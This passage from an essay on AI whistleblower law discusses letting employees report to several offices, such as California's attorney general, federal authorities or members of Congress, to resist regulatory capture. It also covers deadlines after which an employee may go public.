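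One remedy is to let a whistleblower report to more than one office. If each of two offices had a 30% chance of burying her report, and the chances were independent, both would bury it only 9% of the time. In practice the chances may not be independent, because the same lobbyists may have influenced both offices. Moss and Carpenter describe economic models in which splitting power between regulators makes collusion more expensive, but they warn that it also spreads scarce expertise more thinly. Receiving reports takes less expertise than judging them, so two offices could both take reports and share the same engineers.

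SB 53 already lets covered employees report to either the state attorney general or a federal authority. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, whose office runs the emergency service, so no single politician controls both. The federal bill would also let employees report to any member of Congress. A company would find it hard to capture all 535 members, though a member without technical staff might not know what to do with a report.

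Courts and journalists are even harder for one industry to control. In 1980, after the national press covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste despite fierce objections from the chemical industry. Carpenter and Moss's contributors found similar effects in mining, where inspectors became stricter after well-publicised disasters.

A whistleblower law should therefore let people go public when officials fail to act, and it needs a deadline so that a captured agency can't prevent disclosure by never replying. For example, the law could let an employee speak publicly if the regulator has not opened an inquiry within 30 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent, as long as she leaves out details that would help someone carry out an attack. The engineer has three weeks before the launch, so she would have to rely on the exception for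 imminent danger.
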